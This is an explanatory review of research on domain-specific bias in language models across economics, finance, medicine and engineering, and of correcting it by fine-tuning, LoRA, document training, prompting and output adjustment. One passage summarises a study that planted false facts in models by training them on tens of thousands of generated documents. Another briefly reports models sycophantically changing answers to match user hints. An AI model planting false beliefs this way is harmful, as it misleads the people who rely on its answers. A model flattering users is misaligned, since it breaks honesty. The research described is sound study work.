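# Correcting Domain-Specific Bias in Language Models by Fine-Tuning and Expert Feedback: What Works and Where It Stops

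## What is a domain-specific bias, and how could further training correct it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask these models specialist questions, such as what a share will return next month or whether a patient's message is urgent. A domain-specific bias is a consistent tilt in a model's answers within one specialist field. Researchers have reported such biases in finance, economics and engineering. Some have tried to remove them by training the finished model a little further on examples chosen for the purpose or on experts' judgements.

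A domain-specific bias is a tendency to make errors in the same direction within one subject area. Suppose an engineer asks a model a hundred questions about how much weight various timber beams can carry, all answerable with a standard formula. If the model never saw the formula in training, its answers will vary widely out of ignorance. If it uses the formula but makes arithmetic mistakes, it will make random errors, too high about as often as too low. But if ninety of the hundred answers are too low, typically by about a fifth, and the same model does well on steel, it has a bias about timber, and the engineer can predict that its next answer will probably be too low as well. The distinction affects the remedy, because asking each question twenty times and averaging the answers removes most random error but doesn't reduce a bias.

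Real models usually show a mixture. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 models to predict the direction of cause-and-effect findings from economics and finance journals. It focused on findings where two schools of thought expect different results. For example, believers in free markets expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while believers in government intervention expect employment to hold up. The models did worse on these questions than on uncontested ones, possibly just because the questions were harder. But 17 of the 20 were also right more often when the published result agreed with the interventionist view than when it agreed with the market view, and this gap remained when the two sets of questions were matched for difficulty.

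### Three kinds of reference standard

A bias is always relative to a reference standard, which is the answer, or the spread of answers, that a researcher compares with the model's own. The quality of the available standard varies enormously, and much of what anyone can claim about a correction depends on it.

Bias is easiest to identify when the researcher can compute the right answer or wait and observe it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave a model number series in which each value is a fixed fraction of the one before, plus a random shock. If the fraction is 0.2 and the last value was 50, the best forecast of the next is 10, and a model that answers 30 is giving too much weight to recent values. They also asked for forecasts of monthly returns on large American shares. No formula gives the right forecast for these, but the actual return can be observed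 a month later. Actual returns are a much rougher standard, because luck dominates any single month and a bias shows only across a great many of them.

In other fields, there is no independent way to check the experts' judgement. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, trained models to sort messages from patients at Stanford's clinics by whether they were urgent and whether they should go to a physician or a medical assistant. They used one physician's judgement, based on written criteria, as the reference standard and excluded ambiguous messages. If a colleague had sorted the same messages differently, no formula or later event in the data would have settled who was right.

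Sometimes there is no agreed answer. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, asked models to rate possible sources of engineering ideas. For a light material stronger than carbon fibre, for example, one might study the club of the mantis shrimp or screen candidate structures by computer simulation. Each model had to estimate the probability that each source would lead to something better than the current best. Nobody knows those probabilities. *Bioalignment* uses a sensible convention, counting a model as neutral if it gives biological and synthetic sources about the same average score. Whether a model that favours one kind of source is making an error is still part of the dispute. For a similar reason, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, write of political "stances" instead of "bias", which readers tend to hear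 as something in need of correction.

These cases apply to individual questions rather than whole fields. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, contrast "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" with a question about the current immigration rate. Both concern immigration, but only the second is a matter of fact. Similarly, in economics, there is a reference standard for what a published study found about a minimum wage in one place, but not for whether a government ought to raise the minimum wage.

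### Where a tilt can enter

Developers train a model in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups into pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts it to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training then usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example questions paired with the desired answers. After that comes preference feedback, in which people compare answers to the same question and pick the better one, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Developers train the model on these comparisons either through a reward model that learns to score answers or directly, with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

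Bias can enter at any of these stages, but pretraining leaves the most room for it. Gao and colleagues suspect that their model over-extrapolates because financial journalism, analysts' reports and investment forums often treat the latest trend as permanent. This is plausible, but they did not examine the text. Ceron and colleagues did examine training data for political bias, sampling documents from three openly documented models and sorting them by political leaning. Most were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot prove that the documents caused the stances, but the link was already present in most of the base models, before any post-training.

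Bias can appear early in pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from successive points in training for social stereotypes. In one small model, the bias appeared mostly within the first 7 per cent of pretraining, at about the time the model became generally competent at language. The model tended to favour stereotyped wording more strongly where that wording was more common in the training data than the alternative. Later stages of training changed the overall pattern little. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by experiment. It trained two base models on each other's tuning examples as well as their own, then tested for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models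 with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same tuning examples.

The later stages of training can also introduce bias. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on two popular sets of tuning examples and got quite different positions on immigration. One set, made up of real conversations with an earlier chatbot that tended to avoid taking sides, raised the share of neutral answers from one model by 38 percentage points. The other left the share of neutral answers unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points. Some biases hardly appear before post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) concerns models that change an answer because of a hint in the question, such as the user's opinion. Four of its five base models did so only 0.2 to 4 per cent as often as their post-trained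 versions.

Finally, bias can enter through human judgements. Gao and colleagues point out that raters who expect trends to continue may prefer forecasts that assume the same, and training then reinforces the bias. Cruder preferences enter this way too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), models standing in for human judges picked the more structured of two answers 89.5 per cent of the time. On political and moral questions, however, Bhatia and colleagues found that the usual preference data changed models' positions very little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same position.

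### Why a finished model can still change

Even if most biases originate in pretraining, later training may still be able to correct them. Yahia and colleagues argue that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, but they studied only general-purpose post-training, in models of at most 13 billion weights. Their result shows that an early bias survives ordinary tuning, but not whether it survives tuning on examples chosen to counter the stereotypes they measured.

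The way a model is built doesn't rule out correcting a domain-specific bias through further training. A finished model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training adjusts these weights, and it works on a finished model just as it does on a half-finished one. An instruction in the prompt changes only the input, not the weights. Further training requires access to the file, so Gao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that anyone can download. Their extra training cost a few hundred dollars.

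### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Each training example consists of a question and a target answer. In the number-series experiment, the question lists forty past values and asks for a forecast, and the target is the forecast that the formula gives. The software cuts both into tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. It then runs the model over the question and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the first token of the target. It does the same for the second token, given the question and the first, and so on to the end. From these probabilities it computes a single number, the loss:

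loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the target answer. A token adds about 3.0 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.05, about 0.7 if the probability is 0.5, and nothing if it is 1. So the loss falls as the target answer becomes more probable.

Next, the software calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight it is allowed to change would lower the loss, and by how much. It adjusts the weights accordingly, but only by tiny amounts, because a large change would fit the current examples and make the model worse at much else. Then it moves on to the next few examples. Gao and colleagues used about 30,000 examples for the number series and set aside a separate batch to check when further training had stopped helping.

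SFT can correct a bias without anyone stating a rule such as "put less weight on recent values". Each training example adjusts the model slightly. The adjustments due to the details of individual examples largely cancel, while those that correct a shared error add up. The method therefore suits a bias better than scattered mistakes. The choice of target answers matters so much because the same process will introduce a bias as readily as remove one. Savage and colleagues describe SFT as, in many ways, simply training a model to mimic reference answers.

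### LoRA: a small correction to a large model

Adjusting all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and it risks damaging abilities that have nothing to do with the bias. Most of the experiments on correcting domain-specific bias therefore use a shortcut, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The weights of a model sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

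W' = W + BA

A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, their product BA is also a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can be added to W. B and A hold only 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78 per cent of the number in W. Training adjusts only these. The number 16 is the rank of the correction, and Northen and Wang used this rank.

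This saving limits what the correction can do. A reduces the 4,096 numbers that arrive at this point in the model to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction can respond to only 16 different patterns in its input. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change of this sort, and on GPT-3, whose matrices are three times as wide, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. This was encouraging for correcting biases but wasn't evidence about it, because their tasks were things like summarising conversations and turning questions into database queries.

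B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and training begins from the original model. After training, one can add BA to W permanently, and the corrected model runs as fast as the original. Gao and colleagues also value the frozen weights as a way to preserve the model's general abilities while changing only its forecasts. This is reasonable to hope for but not guaranteed, because the correction acts on every input that passes through the matrix, including inputs unrelated to finance.

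### Document training

A model can also be trained on running text, such as articles or reports, instead of questions and answers. In this document training, the loss covers every token of the text rather than only the answer. It is pretraining on a small scale, with documents selected or written for a purpose.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, demonstrated the method clearly by using it to plant false facts in models. They had a language model write 40,000 varied documents (news articles, textbook passages, academic papers) that all took the same false fact for granted. They put a marker at the head of each document and mixed the documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without these steps the model brought up the fact in answer to unrelated questions. They then used LoRA to train a finished model on the mixture. One of the facts was that bakers set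 the oven to 450°F for a cake, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model would use the fact in other tasks, they asked it for things like code for a smart oven. Planted facts generally carried over to such tasks unless they were glaringly false.

Documents are attractive for correcting a bias because they can supply reasons and context that a target answer leaves out. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, argue that question-and-answer pairs teach patterns tied to one kind of situation, while documents force a model towards more general concepts. Their comparison cannot fully isolate that effect. SFT trains only on the tokens in the answers, which were short, so their model learned from about 0.19 million relevant tokens in question-and-answer form and 5.12 million in documents. Any advantage for the documents may be partly due to this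 difference in quantity.

Training can also combine the two formats. Northen and Wang trained one model on a mixture of 65 per cent raw text from biology papers and 35 per cent questions and answers drawn from them. A second model became unstable on that mixture, so they trained it on the questions and answers alone. The order of training can matter too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then went through identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

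## How is such a bias measured, and what would prove a correction?

To show that training has removed a bias, researchers need a measure that separates the bias from ignorance and random variation. This has proved hard in economics, investment and medicine, where several published measurements are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Economics: which way do the errors point?

The economics study by Lee and colleagues, in which most models did better when the published result suited the interventionist view, started from 10,490 findings. Each finding has a cause, an effect and a sign, which records whether the cause raised the effect, lowered it, made no significant difference or had mixed results. The researchers asked four language models which sign the interventionist side and the market side would each expect, without showing them the published result. They counted a finding as contested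 if the models' majority answers for the two sides differed, which was true of 1,056 findings. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications; one accepted 94 per cent of them and the other 98 per cent. The published sign matched the interventionist expectation in 507 contested findings and the market expectation in 371, a total of 878.

Each of the 20 models read a short description of the setting and chose one of the four signs. The commercial models were right 72.5 per cent of the time when the published result favoured the interventionist side and 64.1 per cent when it favoured the market side. For open-weight models, the figures were 66.1 and 51.9 per cent.

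A single accuracy figure would hide this gap, and it also ignores which wrong answer a model gives. Suppose two models each miss 30 of 100 contested questions. One gives the interventionist answer in 15 of its misses and the market answer in the other 15, while the second splits 27 to 3. They are equally accurate, but only the second has a bias. The study therefore also computed a score for the direction of errors:

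directional bias = 100 × (interventionist errors − market errors) / all errors

The first model scores 0 and the second +80. The real models scored much lower than +80, averaging +2.3 for the commercial ones and +7.3 for the others. An even-handed model would have scored somewhat below zero on this test, because a model can make an interventionist error only when the published answer is not interventionist, and the test had fewer questions with a market answer than with an interventionist one. When the researchers used equal numbers of questions from each side, matched by topic and difficulty, the number of models with a positive score rose from 15 to 18.

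Accuracy and bias can increase together, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that bias has fallen. Qwen 3-8B, a small downloadable model, answered 46.3 per cent of the contested questions correctly before its developer's post-training and 57.5 per cent afterwards, but the gap between the two sides also grew, from 9.9 to 20.3 percentage points.

### Investment: arguments that cancel out

If there is no published answer to compare with, a researcher can balance the evidence in the question, so that any consistent preference must come from the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, did this for 427 large American companies. A separate model invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell each share, with every reason to buy predicting a 5 per cent rise and every reason to sell predicting a 5 per cent fall. Six models then had to choose "buy" or "sell" ten times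 per company, with the reasons reshuffled each time. The preference score was the absolute difference between the numbers of buys and sells, divided by ten.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.86 on the quarter of companies with the highest market value and 0.67 on the quarter with the lowest. Most of the other models showed a weaker pattern of the same kind. Eight buys and two sells give a score of 0.6, and so do two buys and eight sells, so the scores show only that models decide more consistently about large companies, which might mean consistently selling them. The researchers conclude that models prefer large companies, probably because the training data contains more about them, but the scores don't establish that preference. Chance also inflates the score. A model that chose at random between buying and selling would average about 0.25, so GPT-4.1's scores of 0.40 to 0.43 are not far above chance.

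Another part of the study did record direction. It paired a momentum argument (the share has risen and will keep rising) with a contrarian one (it has risen and will fall back), and each argued for "buy" equally often. All six models chose the contrarian argument more often, though for two of them the difference could have been chance. In the forecasting experiment by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the model overestimated how much trends would continue. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different, but they suggest that a bias on one financial task is a poor guide to the bias on another.

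The study also tested how firmly models held to their preferences. Models nearly always changed their decision when they saw only opposing arguments. They did so much less often when they saw three opposing arguments and two supporting ones, and those with the strongest initial preferences changed least often. In the momentum test, the researchers strengthened the opposing arguments until each included a predicted move of 15 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the supporting ones. Most models still switched less than 60 per cent of the time. A bias that disappears when all the evidence points one way can therefore return when the evidence is mixed, as it usually is in practice. The researchers concede that this design is poorly suited to reasoning models, which can simply add up the percentages.

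### Medicine: the same patient twice

Medical researchers often use paired cases, which describe the same symptoms in two patients who differ only in sex or race. For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 pairs from the records of a Boston emergency department, changing only the patient's sex and first name. Five models rated the urgency of each case on the standard five-level scale. The two ratings differed in 9.9 to 43.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the model.

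This flip rate is a poor measure of bias. The model with the highest rate, Nemotron-3-Super, underrated women's urgency about as often as men's. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in only 12.0 per cent of pairs, but these changes underrated the woman 2.15 times as often as the man. The researchers then removed the name, age and sex, which left the two versions of each case practically identical. DeepSeek still changed its rating in 11.9 per cent of pairs, but the ratio fell to 1.00, or 1.25 with the age put back. Most of the flips seem to have been noise, and the bias showed only in how much more often they underrated women than men.

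Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this kind of noise directly by running 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything. Their main model gave different decisions in 8.7 per cent of comparisons between runs. They also worked out why flip rates are so insensitive to bias. If a model recommends intensive care with probability p₁ for one version of a case and p₂ for the other, then

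expected flip rate = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + (p₂ − p₁)²

The first two terms are noise, the rate at which the model disagrees with itself when run twice on the same version, averaged over the two versions. The bias, p₂ − p₁, enters only as its square. If p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.6, the noise is 0.49 and the bias adds 0.01. In 1,000 pairs one would expect 500 flips, the same number as from running the first version twice. But in 300 of those flips only the second patient gets intensive care, and in 200 only the first does. An unbiased model would produce a roughly even split, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend testing the split.

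In a later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews gave 17 models cases of patients in pain and compared each combination of race and sex with a White man. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Six were significant under a looser test, and all six favoured Black patients, with a higher pain rating or more frequent offers of an opioid. The differences in pain ratings were all reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid decisions were noisier, so a modest bias in them remains possible.

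Other audits have found differences between patient groups. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, three models made 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays, and their recommendations shifted reliably but very slightly with the patient's stated race or sex. In an earlier emergency-department audit, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, nine models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. The audits cover different models, decisions and patient groups, so their results don't support a single conclusion about medical models.

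A badly built pair of test questions can also create a difference in answers. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, began medical exam questions with a sentence giving the patient's race, sex and age, usually 45, and 20.3 per cent of the answers changed. One altered question introduced a 45-year-old white man and then described a 25-year-old woman with painful double vision. A model that changes its answer may be responding to the race, the sex, the age or the contradiction. The researchers acknowledge this and call their method a stress test. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) used more carefully built cases, which clinicians wrote so that the first diagnostic steps should be the same for either sex.

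The choice of names can distort results in a subtler way. In the pain audit, one model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The difference almost vanished when the other groups were compared only with the second name, Todd Walsh.

Even a well-built pair cannot detect a bias that affects all patients equally. In the same audit, the small model llama3.2 3B chose the high dose of an opioid in over 90 per cent of its answers to 50 cases. The clinical expert who wrote the cases had recommended the low dose in every one. A high dose may sometimes be defensible, but the model's answers were consistently skewed towards it, and comparing patients with one another would not have revealed this.

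### How the measurements can mislead

The reference standard used to judge a model may itself be biased. Economics journals, for example, may favour certain questions and results. Of the 878 findings, 57.7 per cent agreed with the interventionist side, and nobody knows whether the same is true of economic effects in general. A model that knew half of the answers and guessed the rest in the same proportions as the journals would be almost 8 points more accurate on the interventionist side, without any preference beyond what it had learned from the literature. When the real models picked one of the two sides' answers, they picked the interventionist one 59.5 per cent of the time, so some of the measured gap may come from reasonable guessing. The economics study does not attribute the gap to ideology alone.

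Expert judgement can itself be biased. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies and found that 72 per cent were bullish and only 26 reports were bearish. A model trained to agree with these analysts would learn almost never to recommend selling. As an alternative standard, Hu and Zhao used later share returns, counting roughly the best 30 per cent as bullish and the worst 30 per cent as bearish. Because they chose those proportions themselves, the comparison cannot show exactly how over-optimistic the analysts were.

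Published research may overrepresent findings of bias. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) found that 22 of the 24 studies they reviewed reported bias, but warned that studies with negative results are less likely to be published.

The form of the question also matters. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so a good test varies the order. The economics study varied both the order and the wording, and the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for commercial models. Other measurements depend much more on the form of the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and compared the resulting rankings with the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. When every question required a definite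 choice, the two rankings for one large Llama model correlated at only about 0.2. Allowing it to answer "depends" or "equal" to the abstract questions raised this to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too reduced the correlation to zero or below for many models, because they made so few definite choices.

What a model states can also differ from what it does. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), the probabilities that a model stated for its own choices differed from those implied by the choices it made. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more favourable, finding that stated probabilities are a useful guide to the direction of a model's beliefs, although its actions need not follow from them. One check is whether a model's choices track the truth better than its stated probabilities can explain. If they do, according to *When Agents Say One Thing and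 Do Another* (2026), the model has information that its stated probabilities leave out. This is a concern for tests that rely on stated probabilities, such as the biological-solutions benchmark of Northen and Wang, because training might change the probabilities a model states without changing what it would recommend to an engineer.

### What a correction would have to show

Suppose an engineer has a model that underestimates the strength of timber beams by 20 per cent on average. She trains it on worked examples, and the average error falls to 5 per cent. If she used the same questions, wording and settings both times, and kept those questions out of the training data, then the bias has shrunk, though her examples may not be the reason.

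Almost any further training can shift a model's answers. Qwen 3-8B's economic bias grew during general post-training, which presumably had nothing to do with minimum wages. The engineer therefore needs a comparison model, trained for just as long and in the same format but on unrelated text. The effect of her examples is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (after − before, corrected model) − (after − before, comparison model)

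If the comparison model's error went from −20 to −16 per cent, 4 of the corrected model's 15 percentage points of improvement came from further training alone and 11 from the examples. A second comparison model, trained on ordinary engineering text, would show whether the examples had to be specially chosen.

She should also repeat the training several times. Each run begins from different random numbers and takes the examples in a different order, so the same method can produce noticeably different models. Asking one model 10,000 questions measures that model precisely but gives little evidence of how reliably the method works. If the training had no real effect, and each run were equally likely to move the bias either way, three runs would all move it in the same direction one time in four, and six runs would do so one time in 32.

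How much the result means depends on which questions are held out. Suppose someone corrects a model using findings about minimum wages, each with the four possible signs. The table below lists tests from nearest to farthest transfer.

| Held-out test | Example | What success makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| New question of the trained kind | Another minimum-wage study, with the same four options | The model memorised the answers |
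| New format or language | A similar question, answered in a paragraph or in Korean | It learned a habit tied to the four options |
| New topic in the field | The effect of a tariff or of public health insurance | It learned a rule about minimum wages only |
| New task | A briefing on a proposed wage law | The correction appears only when someone asks directly about an effect |

In the first test, all findings from the same paper should go into either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the model may recognise the paper. For forecasts, the test months should come after the training months. The questions should also include findings that favour each side. A model trained only on results that favour the market side could close the gap by answering "market" whenever it was unsure, which would improve its accuracy on those questions but reduce it on the other half. Reporting accuracy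 separately for each side would reveal this.

The same precaution helps to detect overcorrection, where training pushes a model past the reference standard into the opposite bias. *EQUITRIAGE* contains a probable example, although it used a prompt instruction instead of training, telling the models to ignore demographics and judge only clinical severity. This brought Gemini-3-Flash closer to parity, reducing its ratio of underrated women to underrated men from 1.34 to 1.10, and did almost nothing for DeepSeek-V3.1. But GPT-4.1-Nano went from 1.11, which was statistically indistinguishable from parity, to 0.80, which means it underrated men more often than women. Its flip rate also rose from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent. A score that omits the direction of the bias, like the one in the investment study, could fail to show such a reversal.

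An average can also hide overcorrection. In the economics study, the gap in favour of interventionist findings averaged 10.5 points overall, but it was 20.2 points for healthcare and only 1.0 for trade. A correction that took 10.5 points off every topic would bring the average to about zero, but it would leave healthcare with almost half its original bias and give trade a bias of 9.5 points in the opposite direction.

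A test that finds no bias after training does not prove the bias is gone, since a small or noisy test will often miss it. The pain audit therefore set a margin, such as one point on the pain scale, and tested whether the data could rule out any larger difference. Someone correcting a bias can do the same, ideally choosing the margin before training. For the timber beams, they would decide how large an error is safe to ignore, then test enough beams to rule out a larger one in either direction.

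## Does fine-tuning work when the right answer is known?

The forecasting experiments by Gao and colleagues are the cleanest test of whether fine-tuning corrects bias, because in one of them a formula gives the right answer. In the other, on stock returns, the only standard for comparison is the actual returns that followed, and fine-tuning overcorrected the bias.

### Forecasting with a known formula

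Each number series follows the rule

xₜ = ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the fraction of each value that carries over to the next, and εₜ is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20. Nobody can predict the shock, so the best forecast leaves it out. If ρ is 0.6 and the last value was 30, the best forecast is 0.6 × 30 = 18 for the next value and 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 for the one after. If ρ is 0, the past is irrelevant and the best forecast is always 0. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is simply the last value.

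Gao and colleagues took this design from an earlier experiment on about 207 people, who overreacted to new values, most of all when ρ was low. The model saw the last forty values as a list of numbers, without being told ρ, and forecast the next two. It then saw the next value and forecast again. It therefore forecast most values twice, once from two steps away and once from one step away, and the change between the two forecasts is called the revision. For each of six values of ρ, from 0 to 1, the researchers fitted this equation:

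actual value − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

Suppose the model raises its forecast from 5 to 15 after seeing a high value. If a and b are both zero, the actual value will average 15, and the revision was justified. For the original model, b was −0.456 when ρ was 0. The actual value would then average about 10.4, so the model should have raised its forecast by 5.4 instead of 10. The overreaction weakened steadily as ρ rose, with b reaching −0.260 when ρ was 1, but it remained statistically significant throughout. People had shown the same pattern.

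The researchers trained Qwen3-32B with LoRA on about 30,000 examples from 128 new series for each ρ, then tested it on series it had never seen. Each training target was the formula's forecast, not the value that followed. In the example above, the target is 18, although the next value could easily have been −2 or 38. The model could therefore learn the rule without averaging out the shocks.

After training, b was −0.073 when ρ was 0 and between −0.068 and −0.003 for the other five values of ρ. None of the six was statistically distinguishable from zero. But all six were negative, which would happen only one time in 64 if the bias were gone, so a little overreaction probably remains.

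The forecasts are more informative than b. The table compares their standard deviation with the one the formula gives for the best forecasts. It omits ρ = 1, because the standard deviation of such a series grows without limit.

| ρ | One step: best | One step: original | One step: tuned | Two steps: best | Two steps: original | Two steps: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | 0 | 21.2 | 12.1 |
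| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 21.7 | 11.8 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 23.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 16.0 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | 21.3 | 35.2 | 26.5 |

Fine-tuning works well for one-step-ahead forecasts. The original model's forecasts varied almost as much when ρ was 0 as when it was 0.4. After tuning, they varied about as much as they should at every ρ.

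The correction is only partial for forecasts two steps ahead. When ρ is 0, the right forecast is always 0, but the tuned model's forecasts averaged 6.0 and half of them were above 10. The original model's forecasts averaged 3.0, so training doubled the average error, although it reduced the scatter. Gao and colleagues do not discuss this upward shift, and their equation cannot reveal it because the constant a includes any error that is the same every time.

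The poor two-step forecasts also make b look better than it should. A model whose two-step forecasts were a perfect 0 when ρ is 0, and whose one-step forecasts strayed from 0 by a tiny amount, would have a b of −1, because every revision it made would be a mistake. That is far worse than the original model's −0.456, even though such a model would be an excellent forecaster. Most of the tuned model's revisions, by contrast, sensibly abandon a bad two-step forecast, which pulls b towards zero. The change in b from −0.456 to −0.073 is therefore a poor guide to how much bias training removed. The typical one-step error when ρ was 0, which fell from 18.9 to 4.0, is a better guide.

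Longer forecasts seem to be harder for other models too. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ran a similar experiment on six commercial models, using charts instead of lists of numbers. Without special training, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to the right forecasts one step ahead but overreacted five steps ahead. Three smaller models overreacted even one step ahead. All six models are now old, but the result complicates the theory that over-extrapolation comes from financial writing in the training data, because the larger models were presumably trained on plenty of it too.

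The test series were new but otherwise like the training series, with the same prompt, the same six values of ρ, the same average of zero and shocks of the same size, so they test only near transfer. A model could do well on them by learning to pull its forecasts towards zero, which would make its forecasts badly wrong for a series that fluctuates around 100. Testing it on series with a different average, or with a ρ of 0.5 or 0.9, would show whether it had learned the general rule. Gao and colleagues report no comparison model trained on unrelated material, though an improvement this large and this close to the formula is hard to attribute to further training in general.

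### Could a better prompt do the same?

Rewording the prompt takes much less work than retraining, so Gao and colleagues tried two additions to it on the same test series. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" barely changed b, which went from −0.456 to −0.472 when ρ was 0 and from −0.260 to −0.255 when ρ was 1. A paragraph that defined extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it worked better, roughly halving b from −0.315 to −0.155 when ρ was 0.8. But when ρ was 0, where the overreaction was worst, b only moved from −0.456 to −0.438.

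Prompting other models has had similarly modest results. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o a year of monthly returns on the American stock market and asked whether the market would rise or fall over the next six months. They measured how strongly its answers depended on the latest month's return. Asking it to choose a suitable statistical model reduced this dependence from 9.17 to 7.61. The best prompt, which summarised research on how investors extrapolate and suggested considering whether the trend would reverse, reduced it to 6.21, or by about a third. General advice to avoid human biases had little effect. Green concluded in a talk that an effective remedy would have to change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning (summarised in Markus' Academy, *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, 2026).

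More advice can make models' answers worse. When Bini and colleagues told twelve models to think like a rational investor, the share of rational answers rose by only 3.3 percentage points on questions about beliefs, such as estimating a probability, and by 4.3 points on questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. They then added a summary of the errors people make with risky choices and an instruction to avoid them. This reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 points on the three questions they tested. In the forecasting experiment, telling the large models what kind of formula generated the series made their one-step forecasts more biased.

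Prompts do better against some other biases. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, added misleading sentences to 1,273 medical exam questions, such as a remark that most colleagues favour a particular wrong answer. This reduced Mixtral's accuracy from 51.8 to about 44 per cent, and a warning about the bias raised it to 48.4. GPT-4 recovered fully when the prompt included one bad and one good worked example, averaging 75.2 per cent compared with 72.7 per cent on the original questions. But the bias in this study came from a sentence in the prompt, which a model can learn to ignore, while over-extrapolation appears when the prompt contains only numbers.

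Gao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that rewording the input cannot correct the bias. They tried two prompts on one model, and neither contained a worked example, while the fine-tuned model was trained on about 30,000. A fairer test would put a few dozen series with their correct forecasts into the prompt. Still, fine-tuning clearly beat both prompts.

### Adjusting the output or a single neuron

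Models can also be corrected without retraining. Some models favour an answer such as "No" whatever the question. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) corrected this by subtracting a model's average score (a log-probability) for each answer from its scores on new questions. They calculated the averages from about 100 questions, with equal numbers of each correct answer. On one reading test, this raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 59.0 to 87.9 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed on exam questions with four options, where the models had less of a preference to begin with.

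The correction rarely worked outside the setting in which it was calculated. It kept at least 80 per cent of its benefit in only 22 per cent of cases when the averages came from a different set of questions, and in 10 per cent when they came from a different model or prompt format.

Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, added a constant to one of the many thousands of intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes each token. They call this number a neuron. To choose it, they looked for neurons that strongly influenced whether the model preferred "buy" or "sell". They worked out the right constant for each candidate on some companies, then kept the neuron that gave the most accurate control on the other companies.

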